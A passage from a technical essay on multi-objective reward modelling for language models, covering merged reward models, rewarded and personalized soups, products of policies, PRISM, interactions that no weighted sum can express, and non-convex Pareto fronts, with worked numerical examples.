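Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the parameters of the two reward models and r₁ and r₂ their scores for some answer. The merged network has the parameters φ_λ = (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂, so with λ = 0.2 it is 80% correctness model and 20% brevity model. If both models are close to the merged network, the earlier argument for equal averages carries over. Multiplied by 1 − λ and λ, the two models' distances from the merged network again add up to zero, which leaves

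r(φ_λ) ≈ (1 − λ) · r₁ + λ · r₂

The merged model therefore scores answers roughly as a weighted sum would and has the same limits, such as a fixed rate of exchange between the criteria. It also has the same problem with units, and the developer can't normalise the individual scores because the merged network outputs only their total.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance between the models. Models of different criteria probably lie further apart than WARM's runs did, because they learned from different labels. Take a toy network with the score

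a₁b₁x + a₂b₂y

where x is evidence that the answer is correct and y is evidence that it is brief. The correctness model has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other two parameters at 0, and the brevity model has the reverse. The merged network's score is (1 − λ)²x + λ²y. With λ = 0.2 this is 0.64x + 0.04y, so correctness counts 16 times as much as brevity when the developer asked for 4 times. With λ = 0.5 the ratio is right, but both coefficients are 0.25 instead of 0.5, which has the same effect in training as doubling the KL penalty β.

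The approximation can still hold in practice. *Merge and Guide* reports a close match for models trained on different criteria. A developer can check any pair by scoring a sample of answers with both models and comparing the weighted sum of their scores with the merged model's score. Even with a perfect match, merging would only save computation, and a reward model with several outputs already produces all its scores in one pass. Merging makes most sense for someone who already has several separate reward models and lacks the computing power to run them all during training.

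### Rewarded soups

Averaging policies has a clearer benefit, because it lets the developer choose the trade-off after training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from one language model that can already follow instructions. They run reinforcement learning on it once for each reward, which produces specialised policies with parameters θ₁, …, θ_N, and then average these parameters in proportions λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to 1. A developer can find good proportions by trying several on a validation sample, which requires generating answers but no further training.

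The usual alternative to averaging parameters is to train a new policy for every set of coefficients. If the coefficients change in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two criteria and 66 for three. Averaging takes one run per criterion.

The method depends on two hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, applied here to rewards. For every criterion k,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

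so the averaged policy earns at least the corresponding average of the specialised policies' rewards. The second hypothesis is stronger and says that the averaged policies cover the whole Pareto front. An averaged policy could satisfy the first and still be worse than one trained directly on the weighted sum. The true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues used policies trained on weighted sums as their standard of comparison.

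The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model mainly scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. For a news story about mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires, the policy trained for completeness described the killings and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The policy trained for accuracy wrote only that "vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death". As λ increased, the averaged policies' summaries mostly became shorter and less specific but remained grammatical.

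Rame and colleagues compared whole sets of compromises by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the soup's area was 0.367 and direct training's was 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the soup was slightly better, at 1.176 to 1.186. For image captions scored by BLEU1 and ROUGE, two measures of overlap with human captions, both areas were 0.140. The soup therefore came close to direct training while using two training runs instead of many.

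The paper's other text experiments provide less evidence about trade-offs. For technical questions, film reviews and a chat assistant, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. Policies trained on such similar rewards should be easy to average.

Averaging seems to work better when the rewards are similar. When Rame and colleagues trained an image generator on two models of aesthetic taste, the soup did better than direct training. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second policy even improved the first policy's score on its own reward, perhaps because averaging also reduces random variation between runs. The results got worse when they added a reward for safe-for-work images, which was inversely correlated with image quality. Direct training did better than the soup on captions scored by BLEU1 and METEOR, another overlap measure.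 Training on METEOR had made the other caption scores worse, so these two rewards conflicted more.

A larger training budget can improve the trade-off between criteria. In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues also trained a policy on the equally weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE. Including this policy in the interpolation gave better compromises than interpolating between the two specialised policies alone. The original soup therefore missed part of the available front, contrary to the second hypothesis.

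### When a soup is optimal

Rame and colleagues prove that soups are optimal in a simplified case where each reward falls quadratically as the parameters move away from their best values:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i is how sharply reward i falls. Suppose a user wants to maximise (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best parameters as (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with

λ = μη₂ / ((1 − μ)η₁ + μη₂)

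The best policy lies exactly on the line between the specialised policies, but λ equals μ only if both rewards fall equally sharply. If the second reward falls three times as sharply as the first, the best policy for equal reward coefficients is at λ = 0.75.

In a more realistic version, each reward can be more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Every parameter then has its own best λ, while a soup applies a single λ to all of them. Suppose each specialised policy scores 1 on its own criterion and 0 on the other. The policy halfway between them scores 0.75 on both. For a user who weighs the criteria equally, the best possible policy can exceed this by at most

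(M − 1)² / (4(M − 1)² + 16M)

where M is the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the two rewards' sensitivities. The bound is 0.03 for M = 2 and 0.17 for M = 10. Rame and colleagues expect M to be larger for rewards that conflict, which would fit their experiments. However, the quadratic form is realistic only if the policies stay close together. The proof also assumes that each policy reaches the maximum of its reward, and developers usually stop well short of that to avoid reward hacking.

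### Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on six preferences, arranged in three conflicting pairs. An answer can suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one preference from each pair, which makes eight possible combinations. They trained a separate policy for each preference, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu and using GPT-4's judgements as training data. They then averaged the parameters of the three policies that matched a user's choices.

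The strongest baseline was a single policy with the user's three preferences in its prompt. It was trained on all eight combinations of preferences, using the average of the three rewards. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the answers to 50 prompts. The win rates below exclude ties.

| | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Soup against prompted policy | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Soup's average against all methods | 55.2% | 55.3% |
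| Prompted policy's average against all methods | 52.5% | 58.7% |

The human judgments deserve more weight, because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. Human judges rated the prompted policy better than the soup, although the soup still beat ordinary training on general preferences by 55.0% to 45.0%. Jang and colleagues chose which version of each policy to test by its average reward on the same 50 prompts used in the test, so all the trained policies may look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

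The soup was easier to extend to new preferences. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the number of combinations rose to 16. They trained two new policies for the soup but retrained the prompted policy on all 16 combinations, and GPT-4 preferred the soup in 59.1% of the decided comparisons. They argue that as preferences are added, the training needed grows linearly for the soup but exponentially for the prompted policy. This assumes that a prompted policy has to train on every combination, and they didn't test it on combinations it hadn't seen.

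### The exact optimum multiplies probabilities

A soup is an approximation even when everything goes well, because the best policy for a weighted sum has a known form and it isn't an average of parameters. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy for criterion k alone is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). Raise each of these policies to the power of its coefficient w_k and multiply them. If the coefficients add up to 1, the result is

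π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · π_K^w_K ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum. A developer with the exact specialised policies could therefore construct the best policy for any such coefficients without more training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 0.5. The first two are each good on one criterion, and the third is fairly good on both.

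| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on criterion 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score on criterion 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Best policy for criterion 1 | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Best policy for criterion 2 | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Product, with coefficients of 0.5 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| One of the two policies, picked at random | 37% | 37% | 27% |

Multiplication favours the answer that both policies find acceptable. Picking one of the policies at random leaves it as rare as before.

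The product is hard to compute for real answers because it applies to whole answers, and there are far too many to list. A practical system instead multiplies the probabilities of the next token and rescales them at every step, which can give a different result. Suppose two policies both start an answer with A or B equally often. After A, they agree completely on the next token. After B, there are two possible continuations, and each policy gives 99% to a different one. Under the exact product with equal coefficients, 83% of answers start with A, because every answer that starts with B has a low probability under at least one policy. The token-by-token product starts with A only 50% of the time because it ignores the later disagreement.

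Interpolating parameters adds another approximation. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, so averaging the logits of several policies is equivalent to multiplying their next-token probabilities and rescaling. By the same first-order argument as for reward models, a soup of nearby policies has approximately the average of their logits, so it approximates this token-by-token product. In a captioning experiment by Rame and colleagues, averaging the predictions of two policies worked better than averaging their parameters, but it doubles the computation needed to generate an answer.

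### The cost of fixing coefficients before training

The value of choosing coefficients later depends on how much a user loses when someone else has already chosen them. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this loss as a capability tax. As the KL penalty weakens, a policy trained with one set of coefficients puts nearly all its probability on the best answer under that set. Gans compares this policy with a system that picks the best answer the original model could give after the user's coefficients are known. If the two sets of coefficients favour different answers and the penalty is weak enough, the second system does better on average.

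In the earlier painkiller example, the user whose coefficients gave more weight to brevity preferred the short answer B by 0.7 points. If the policy was trained with the other coefficients and learned to always give the long answer A, this user loses up to 0.7 points. If half of all users have this user's preferences, the average loss across all users is up to 0.35 points.

The comparison assumes an ideal system that always finds the best answer without extra computation, whereas a real system has to sample answers. If the original model gives answer B 1% of the time, 16 samples will include it only 15% of the time. Gans therefore recommends building preferences into the policy when they are stable or when sampling many answers would take too long. If developers must fix uncertain coefficients in advance, he suggests a stronger KL penalty, which keeps more alternatives available.

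Soups and products of policies let users choose a trade-off after training with less sampling, but a weak KL penalty can harm them too. Each specialised policy may then give a good compromise answer such a low probability that training almost never samples it. The exact formula would still recover this answer, but a trained network is likely to estimate such small probabilities poorly.

### Training policies to be combined

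Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train policies specifically so that they can be multiplied. Their method, PRISM, uses one policy for each reward and a "negative" policy that learns to give answers that fail on at least one criterion. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells it which policy to act as. For each token, PRISM computes

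z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − γ · z_neg

where the z's are logits and the coefficients satisfy α₁ + … + α_N − γ = 1. Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes the tokens it favours less likely. The corresponding reward is a weighted sum minus a penalty that grows when any one score is low, so PRISM maximises a pure weighted sum only if γ is zero.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO trained on either the sum or the product of the rewards. On science questions, with rewards for correctness and for following a required format, PRISM had the highest overall score for all three models they tested. This score averages the share of answers in the right format, the share that are correct and the share that are both. PRISM led the best baseline by 17.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and by 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. They report a lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of PRISM's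 averages for that model doesn't match the three shares it should average. Recalculating it the way the other averages were calculated reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

PRISM's largest gain came mostly from better formatting. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised DeepSeek's share of correctly formatted answers to 81%, while no baseline exceeded 28%. Accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 30.8% with the best baseline. The differences were smaller on tool calling, where PRISM led GDPO by 1.3 points on one measure of accuracy and trailed it by 0.2 points on another. On three sets of chat prompts, PRISM scored slightly higher than every baseline on helpfulness and harmlessness.

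These comparisons don't include a soup, so they can't show whether combining logits works better than averaging parameters. Combining logits does take more compute. With three rewards, PRISM runs the shared model four times for every token, though in parallel to limit the delay. Part of the benefit also comes from the negative policy, which a soup doesn't have. Removing that policy lowered accuracy on the second tool-calling measure from 36.2% to 34.8%.

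Users can change PRISM's coefficients after training, but the effect on accuracy may be small. Liang and colleagues tried three settings on one part of the tool-calling benchmark, each with a coefficient of 0.55 for one reward and 0.25 for the other two. As expected, accuracy was highest when correctness had the largest coefficient, but at 31.5% it was barely above the 31.1% in their main results. The sub-policies also depend partly on the coefficients used in training, because they learn from answers that the combined policy generates. A user who later chooses very different coefficients is therefore combining sub-policies that had little training on the answers the new mixture tends to give.

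## Which preferences can no weighted sum express?

Soups and products of policies let a developer choose the coefficients later, but they still aim at the best policy for a weighted sum. Some preferences don't match any weighted sum. The clearest examples are preferences where doing better on a criterion improves one answer but makes another worse.

### A coefficient that would need two signs

Confident wording, for example, makes a correct answer more useful, because needless hedges leave the reader unsure what to do, but it makes a wrong answer more harmful, because the reader is more likely to act on it. The table gives invented rewards for the four combinations of correct or wrong answers with confident or hedged wording, and the closest weighted sum.

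| | True reward | Best weighted sum | Best policy for the true reward | Best policy for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 3 | 2.25 | 70% | 37% |
| Correct, hedged | 2 | 2.75 | 26% | 60% |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | −0.75 | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong, confident | −2 | −1.25 | 0.5% | 1% |

With each criterion scored 1 or 0, a weighted sum has the form

R = a + b · correct + d · confident

The confident answer should win when both answers are correct, and the hedged answer should win when both are wrong. No single value of d can produce both results, because the first requires d to be positive and the second requires it to be negative.

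Least squares, which minimises the total squared error over the four rewards, averages the effects of each criterion. Confidence adds 1 to the reward for a correct answer and subtracts 2 from the reward for a wrong one, so d = −0.5. Correctness adds 2 for a hedged answer and 5 for a confident one, so b = 3.5. The constant a is −0.75. The resulting sum ranks the hedged correct answer first, with 2.75 against 2.25 for the confident correct answer. The last two columns of the table show the results of the earlier formula for the best penalised policy, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of 25%. Training on the sum makes the policy hedge most of its correct answers.

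The value of d also depends on the answers in the data. If a share p of them are correct, and correct and wrong answers are equally often confident, then

d = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−2) = 3p − 2

Confidence gets a positive coefficient when more than two thirds of the answers are correct. On easy questions with p = 0.9, d is 0.7. The sum then ranks the correct answers properly but scores a confident mistake above a hedged one. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) also proves that a linear fit to two yes-or-no criteria can give the larger coefficient to the criterion that matters less, depending on which combinations are common in the data. This can happen even when the ratings contain no noise.

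The interaction term measures how far the effect of one criterion depends on the other:

I = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

In r(1,0), the 1 means the answer is correct and the 0 means it is hedged. The term I equals the effect of confidence on a correct answer minus its effect on a wrong one, which is 1 − (−2) = 3. It is always zero for a weighted sum because a, b and d cancel. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the best weighted sum misses each reward by I/4, or 0.75.

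A weighted sum can sometimes rank answers correctly despite an interaction. If confidence added 3 to a correct answer and 1 to a wrong one, the interaction I would be 2, but a sum with d = 2 could still rank all four answers correctly if correctness had a large enough weight. The sum fails in the earlier example because the effect of confidence changes sign between correct and wrong answers.

A developer who knows about an interaction can add it to the list of criteria. With a third score that is 1 only when an answer is both correct and confident, the sum

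R = 2 · correct − 2 · confident + 3 · both

reproduces all four rewards. What a sum can express therefore depends on which criteria it adds up. But 19 criteria, as in ArmoRM, have 171 pairs and over 500,000 possible combinations of any size, so someone has to guess which ones matter.

### Preferences that become sums after a transformation

Many preferences that look non-linear turn into sums once each score has its own curve. If the first few words saved are worth more than later ones, a developer can replace the brevity score x with its square root and add that instead. A preference has an additive representation if some set of curves h₁, h₂, … makes

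h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_K(x_K)

rank all answers correctly. Products of positive scores are in this class. Suppose the value of an answer is its correctness times its clarity, each scored from 1 to 4. Comparing the lowest and highest scores gives an interaction term of 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9. But log(xy) = log x + log y, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction disappears, and the ranking stays the same because a logarithm preserves order. (With a score of 0 the method breaks down, because clarity then makes no difference to an answer with zero correctness.)

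A preference can be linear in the raw scores, additive after a transformation of each score, or not additive under any transformation. The confident-answer example belongs to the last group because a transformation can replace the confidence scores 0 and 1 with any two numbers, but the difference between them is still the same for correct and wrong answers.

One test for this is preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if people rank the scores in that group the same way no matter where the others are fixed. Confidence fails this test, because people prefer more of it at one level of correctness and less at another. With three or more criteria, the condition also applies to trade-offs. If people would give up one point of clarity for two points of brevity in a correct answer, the condition requires them to accept the same exchange in a wrong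 one. Gérard Debreu studied the condition in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed it for practical decisions in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

Every additive preference passes this test. When two answers have equal scores on some criteria, those criteria add the same amount to both totals and can't affect which is higher. Failing the test therefore rules out every sum of transformed scores. Passing it guarantees an additive representation under Debreu's conditions, which include at least three criteria that matter, scores that vary continuously, and independence for every group of criteria. With two criteria, or with only a few score levels, it isn't enough. Here is a counterexample, with correctness and clarity each scored from 1 to 3:

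| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Correctness 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Correctness 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Every row and every column rises, so more of either criterion is always better and both pass the test. Suppose nevertheless that curves f for correctness and g for clarity gave the same ranking. Since 2 is more than 1 and 7 is more than 6,

f(1) + g(2) > f(2) + g(1)

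f(2) + g(3) > f(3) + g(2)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves f(1) + g(3) > f(3) + g(1). The table has the opposite order, 4 against 5, so no such curves exist.

Kitch and Shah also start from a ranking over two criteria with three levels each. They prove that for any larger number of criteria or levels, some preferences rise with every criterion, yet every additive rule misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs. Even rules that also multiply criteria together can't closely match some preferences that rise with every criterion. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often people's preferences resemble them.

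### Why the right ranking isn't enough

Best-of-N selection needs only the right ranking, so it doesn't matter whether a developer uses a product or its logarithm. Bradley–Terry training also depends on the sizes of the differences, because each difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one answer to the other. The interaction term can therefore be read off annotators' choices:

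I = (log odds for confident over hedged when both are correct) − (log odds for confident over hedged when both are wrong)

With the rewards in the example, annotators would choose the confident answer 73% of the time when both answers are correct and 12% of the time when both are wrong. The log odds are 1 and −2, so I is again 3. An additive reward must predict the same percentage in both cases. If it is trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, it predicts 43% for each.

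Some transformations of a reward preserve its ranking of answers but change how often annotators are predicted to prefer one answer to another. Suppose the reward is the product of two scores that can each be 1 or 2. Raising the first score from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the reward if the second score is 1, and 2 if it is 2. Annotators should then prefer the improved answer 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the improvement then adds 0.69 in both cases, which predicts 67% for each. Multiplying the logarithms by a constant would change both predictions equally, so it couldn't match both figures. A developer can apply a nonlinear function to each score before adding, but applying one to the total changes the predicted preferences. It also changes the policy that reinforcement learning produces, since the formula for the best policy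 contains exp(r/β).

Measuring an interaction this way depends on the logistic curve correctly linking rewards to choices. If it doesn't, 73% and 88% might reflect the same underlying improvement. A switch from 73% to 12% is harder to attribute to the wrong curve, because the annotators' majority preference has reversed.

### What a gate can and can't fix

The simplest reply is that coefficients needn't be fixed. The gate that Wang and colleagues built for ArmoRM solves the problem when the fact that decides the matter is in the prompt. A user who asks for a one-line summary wants brevity, and a user who asks for a full tutorial wants detail. No fixed coefficient for brevity suits both, but a sum can work well within each prompt. (ArmoRM's gate can't make a coefficient negative, so it would have to reduce the coefficient for brevity and raise one for detail.)

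Whether an answer is correct depends on the answer. A gate that reads only the prompt gives the same coefficient for confidence to correct and wrong answers, so it can't rank all four answers in the example. It can only estimate how likely the policy is to be right. If half the answers are confident, the best sum for each prompt has a mean squared error of

I² · p(1 − p) / 4

This is 0.56 for a question the policy gets right half the time and 0.20 for one it gets right 90% of the time. The gate can therefore reward confidence on easy questions and penalise it on hard ones, which is better on average than using one fixed coefficient. But on the easy questions, the reward is still higher for confident mistakes than for hedged ones.

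In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that context mattered a lot when they used scores for many criteria to predict which posts moderators had removed from several Reddit communities. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Among communities with longer posts, a single model for all of them reached 0.606. Models fitted to each community separately scored 0.09 to 0.23 higher, and the r/books model reached 0.837. The community is known before anyone reads the post, so a gate could in principle make the same adjustment.

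This benefit wasn't general. On eight other tasks, separate models for parts of a field still did worse than a model that read the whole text. A model that gave each subfield its own coefficients for a shared list of criteria did worse than one that didn't divide the field. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the subfields differed partly in which criteria they used, and changing the coefficients can't add a missing criterion.

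A gate that also reads the answer could set the coefficient for confidence to 3 · correct − 2. The reward would be

R = 2 · correct + (3 · correct − 2) · confident

which reproduces the example exactly. But multiplying out the bracket gives a product of correctness and confidence, so this is a non-linear rule written in the form of a sum. PrefMoE's gate for robot control has this freedom.

### Letting a network learn the overall judgement

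Another reply is that neural networks can learn interactions without anyone listing them. An ordinary reward model's output layer is linear, but it acts on the network's internal state, which is a highly non-linear function of the text. Training on enough comparisons can produce a feature that responds to confident mistakes, and the output layer can give it a negative coefficient. The limits of weighted sums therefore don't apply to a Bradley–Terry model with one output, or to SMORM's output for overall preference.

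A weighted sum can also include interactions if its individual criteria already reflect them. Three of ArmoRM's 19 outputs predict overall ratings, and annotators who rate helpfulness may already mark a confident mistake lower than a hedged one. ArmoRM's sum may express preferences that its list of criteria wouldn't suggest. In both cases, the network learns the interaction only if the training data contain enough examples of it.

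The drawback is that the developer can no longer see how the criteria combine. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), which studies reward models for image generators, instead adds up named attributes with learned coefficients that people can inspect and audit. But the coefficients can mislead when a criterion is missing. In one experiment, where a decision tree defined the preferences, the researchers left out the attributes that the tree used. The learned sum then had large coefficients on attributes with similar meanings, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling".

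In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue for using non-linear rules to combine an AI system's objectives, so as to guard against large losses on any of them. One reader replied that this is ordinary training on a single objective with a more complicated formula, but that keeping the scores separate also lets people inspect them and change the formula while the system is running. A network with one output for overall quality can represent the confident-answer preference, but it doesn't allow either of these.

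### A wrong rule or a missing criterion?

When a weighted sum predicts people's judgements badly, the rule may be too simple, or the list of criteria may be incomplete. A more complex rule can fix only the first problem. If two answers have the same scores on every criterion but people consistently prefer one of them, no rule can rank them correctly from those scores.

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is a true reward that has no correlation with any weighted sum of them. The best weighted sum then predicts that reward no better than a constant does, and its mean squared error equals the reward's variance.

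The proof treats scores as directions in space, with zero covariance playing the role of a right angle. After subtracting their averages, n criteria span at most n dimensions. If there are enough different prompts and answers, some direction remains at right angles to all of them, and a reward that varies in this direction is invisible to every weighted sum. (With only four possible answers and three suitable criteria, a sum plus a constant could fit any reward, so the theorem does need a large enough set of answers.)

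For the two criteria in the confident-answer example, the remaining direction is easy to find. It is a reward of +1 when confidence matches correctness and −1 when it doesn't:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

If all four answers are equally common, this reward is uncorrelated with both correctness and confidence. Yet the two scores determine it completely, so a non-linear rule would predict it perfectly. The theorem would also apply to a reward for kindness if kindness were unrelated to correctness and confidence, but then no rule based on those two scores would help. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to change the rule or add a criterion.

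In CARMO, a method by Gupta and colleagues, a language model writes criteria for each prompt, such as logical flow or depth of explanation, and then scores the answers on them. They report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench without additional training. This supports choosing criteria to suit the prompt, but CARMO still takes a weighted sum of the scores. The list of criteria for each prompt is also finite, so the same theorem applies to the answers to that prompt. CARMO could express the confident-answer preference if the language model happened to write a criterion such as "makes no false claims with confidence", which combines the two qualities before any scores are added.

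### Linear and non-linear rules on the same data

A developer can separate the two problems by fitting a linear rule and a flexible rule to the same scores and comparing their predictions on new examples. If the flexible rule predicts better, that suggests a problem with the sum. If a model that reads the whole text does better still, the criteria are probably incomplete or badly measured.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that learned rules for combining ten AI judges' scores beat simple baselines on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. This isn't a fair test of weighted sums, because the linear baselines only rescale the judges' average or the best single judge's score. A sum with a fitted weight for each judge might have done as well.

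Kitch and Shah make the comparison more directly, using people's own ratings. Tripadvisor users rate a hotel's value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality from 1 to 5 stars, and also give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah predict the overall rating from the other six, using both a linear rule with non-negative coefficients and a flexible rule that assumes only that a higher score never lowers the overall rating. They penalize the flexible rule for departing from a linear one, and choose the strength of the penalty by testing it on held-out data.

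The linear rule had a mean squared error of 0.245 and the flexible one 0.217 on 332,349 reviews from 2019, a fifth of which were reserved for the final test. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement that no rule of this kind could remove, since even the best rising rule chosen with knowledge of the test data would have had an error of 0.204. The flexible rule therefore removed about two thirds of the removable error, but its predictions were only 12% better than the linear rule's. In separate data for business, couples and family trips, the improvement was about 8%.

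Much of this could come from diminishing returns. When the other ratings were 3 stars, better service mattered a lot at the bottom of the scale and hardly at all between 4 and 5 stars. Applying a curve to each score before adding them can represent that without any interaction between the scores.

Peer reviews showed a clearer dependence between criteria. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, in which reviewers scored papers from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the rating when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. The linear rule had a larger error on new reviews than any other version tried. However, an additive total could produce the same pattern if the overall rating rose faster at higher totals. Such a total might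 therefore rank papers as the reviewers did, even though the ratings themselves are not additive.

Kitch and Shah's method also couldn't find a preference like the one about confidence, because it assumes that more of a criterion never hurts. They also cite an interview study by Keswani and co-authors on who should receive a kidney first, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations.

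AI judges may combine criteria differently from people. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 with reviews of the same papers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The rule fitted to GPT-4o's overall ratings differed from the human rule by a mean squared error of about 1.0 on a 10-point scale, and Llama's differed by 5.2. As the presentation score increased, GPT-4o's overall rating rose by smaller and smaller amounts when the other scores were 2, and by larger and larger amounts when they were 3. The human ratings rose almost linearly in both cases. A reward model trained on an AI judge's overall ratings could therefore learn interactions between criteria that people don't share.

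Spangher and colleagues found almost no benefit from non-linear rules. They collected real decisions about 2.8 million texts, such as whether to accept a paper, merge code or upvote a story. Programs and language models scored the texts on criteria the researchers had discovered automatically. Replacing a linear rule with decision trees, neural networks or products of pairs of criteria didn't affect the AUC on new examples.

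Their evidence points to missing criteria instead. For upvotes on short stories, the criteria gave an AUC of 0.665, while a model that also read the stories reached 0.792. The part of that model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap. Going from 8 to 144 written criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the projected limit of 0.668, so writing down more would have helped very little.

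Some of the missing information was outside the texts. The criteria predicted how often a paper would be cited, relative to others from its venue and year, with an AUC of 0.627. Adding how well similar papers had done raised the AUC to 0.746. A paper's novelty depends on what others have written, so a judge who scores one paper at a time may miss it.

The two studies use different metrics, which may explain part of the disagreement. AUC depends only on the ranking, so applying a curve to the total, like the one that could explain the peer reviews, doesn't affect it, though it does affect squared error. Neither study tests people's ratings of chatbot answers, so it remains uncertain how often interactions matter in those ratings.

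Noise in the scores also makes interactions hard to detect. Suppose 70% of the variation in each of two independent scores reflects real quality and the rest is error. Then only 0.7 · 0.7 = 49% of the variation in the product of their deviations from the average reflects real quality, so a flexible rule gains little from the product even if people care about the interaction. An important interaction can also affect few test examples. If 2% of test pairs contain two wrong answers that differ in confidence, a sum that gets all of them backwards loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

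## When does maximising a weighted sum miss an available compromise?

The confident-answer example was about using a weighted sum to state a preference. A developer can also use the sum only to search, by trying many sets of coefficients and looking at the resulting policies. Even then, the search may miss a compromise that the policy could have produced.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is thorough but extremely long, B is extremely short but leaves out nearly everything, and C is moderately thorough and moderately short. Their scores for thoroughness and brevity are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.45, 0.45).

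| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sum with 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Sum with 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the square roots | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |

Suppose A scores 1 and 0 on two criteria, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. With weights w and 1 − w, A totals w, B totals 1 − w, and C totals 0.45. For any w, either A or B totals at least 0.5, so C never wins. Yet C is on the Pareto front of these three options, because neither A nor B is at least as good on both criteria. Ranking the options by their lower score selects C, but it gives no credit for improving any score except the lowest. Adding the square roots of the scores also selects C, so a sum can still favour C if each score is transformed first.

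Someone whose preference really is a weighted sum loses nothing by missing C, because C has a lower weighted sum than A or B. Missing C is a problem for a developer who wants balance and expects equal weights to produce it.

Bouyssou (1999) gives the same kind of example in *Using DEA as a tool for MCDM*, an article on choosing between alternatives with several criteria. He also describes a linear program that tests whether any positive coefficients would put an alternative first. If none would, the program measures how far the alternative falls short under the most favourable coefficients. C's scores would have to be 1.11 times as high, or 0.5 each. Bouyssou warns against ranking alternatives that fail this test below all those that pass, since some of them may be more attractive than most that pass.

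### Fronts that bend inwards

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with one criterion on each axis and a point for each outcome. Outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. Maximising the sum means moving this line as far towards higher scores as it can go while still touching an attainable point. C lies just behind the line from A to B, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), so any line moving outwards passes C before it passes at least one of A and B.

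A front is convex if the attainable points and everything worse than them form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such a front bulges outwards or is straight. On the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, for example, maximising a weighted sum with coefficients in the ratio 3:4 gives the point (0.6, 0.8), and every other point can be reached with a different ratio. The curve √x + √y = 1 has the same endpoints but bends inwards. Its middle point is (0.25, 0.25), but maximising any weighted sum gives one of the ends instead.

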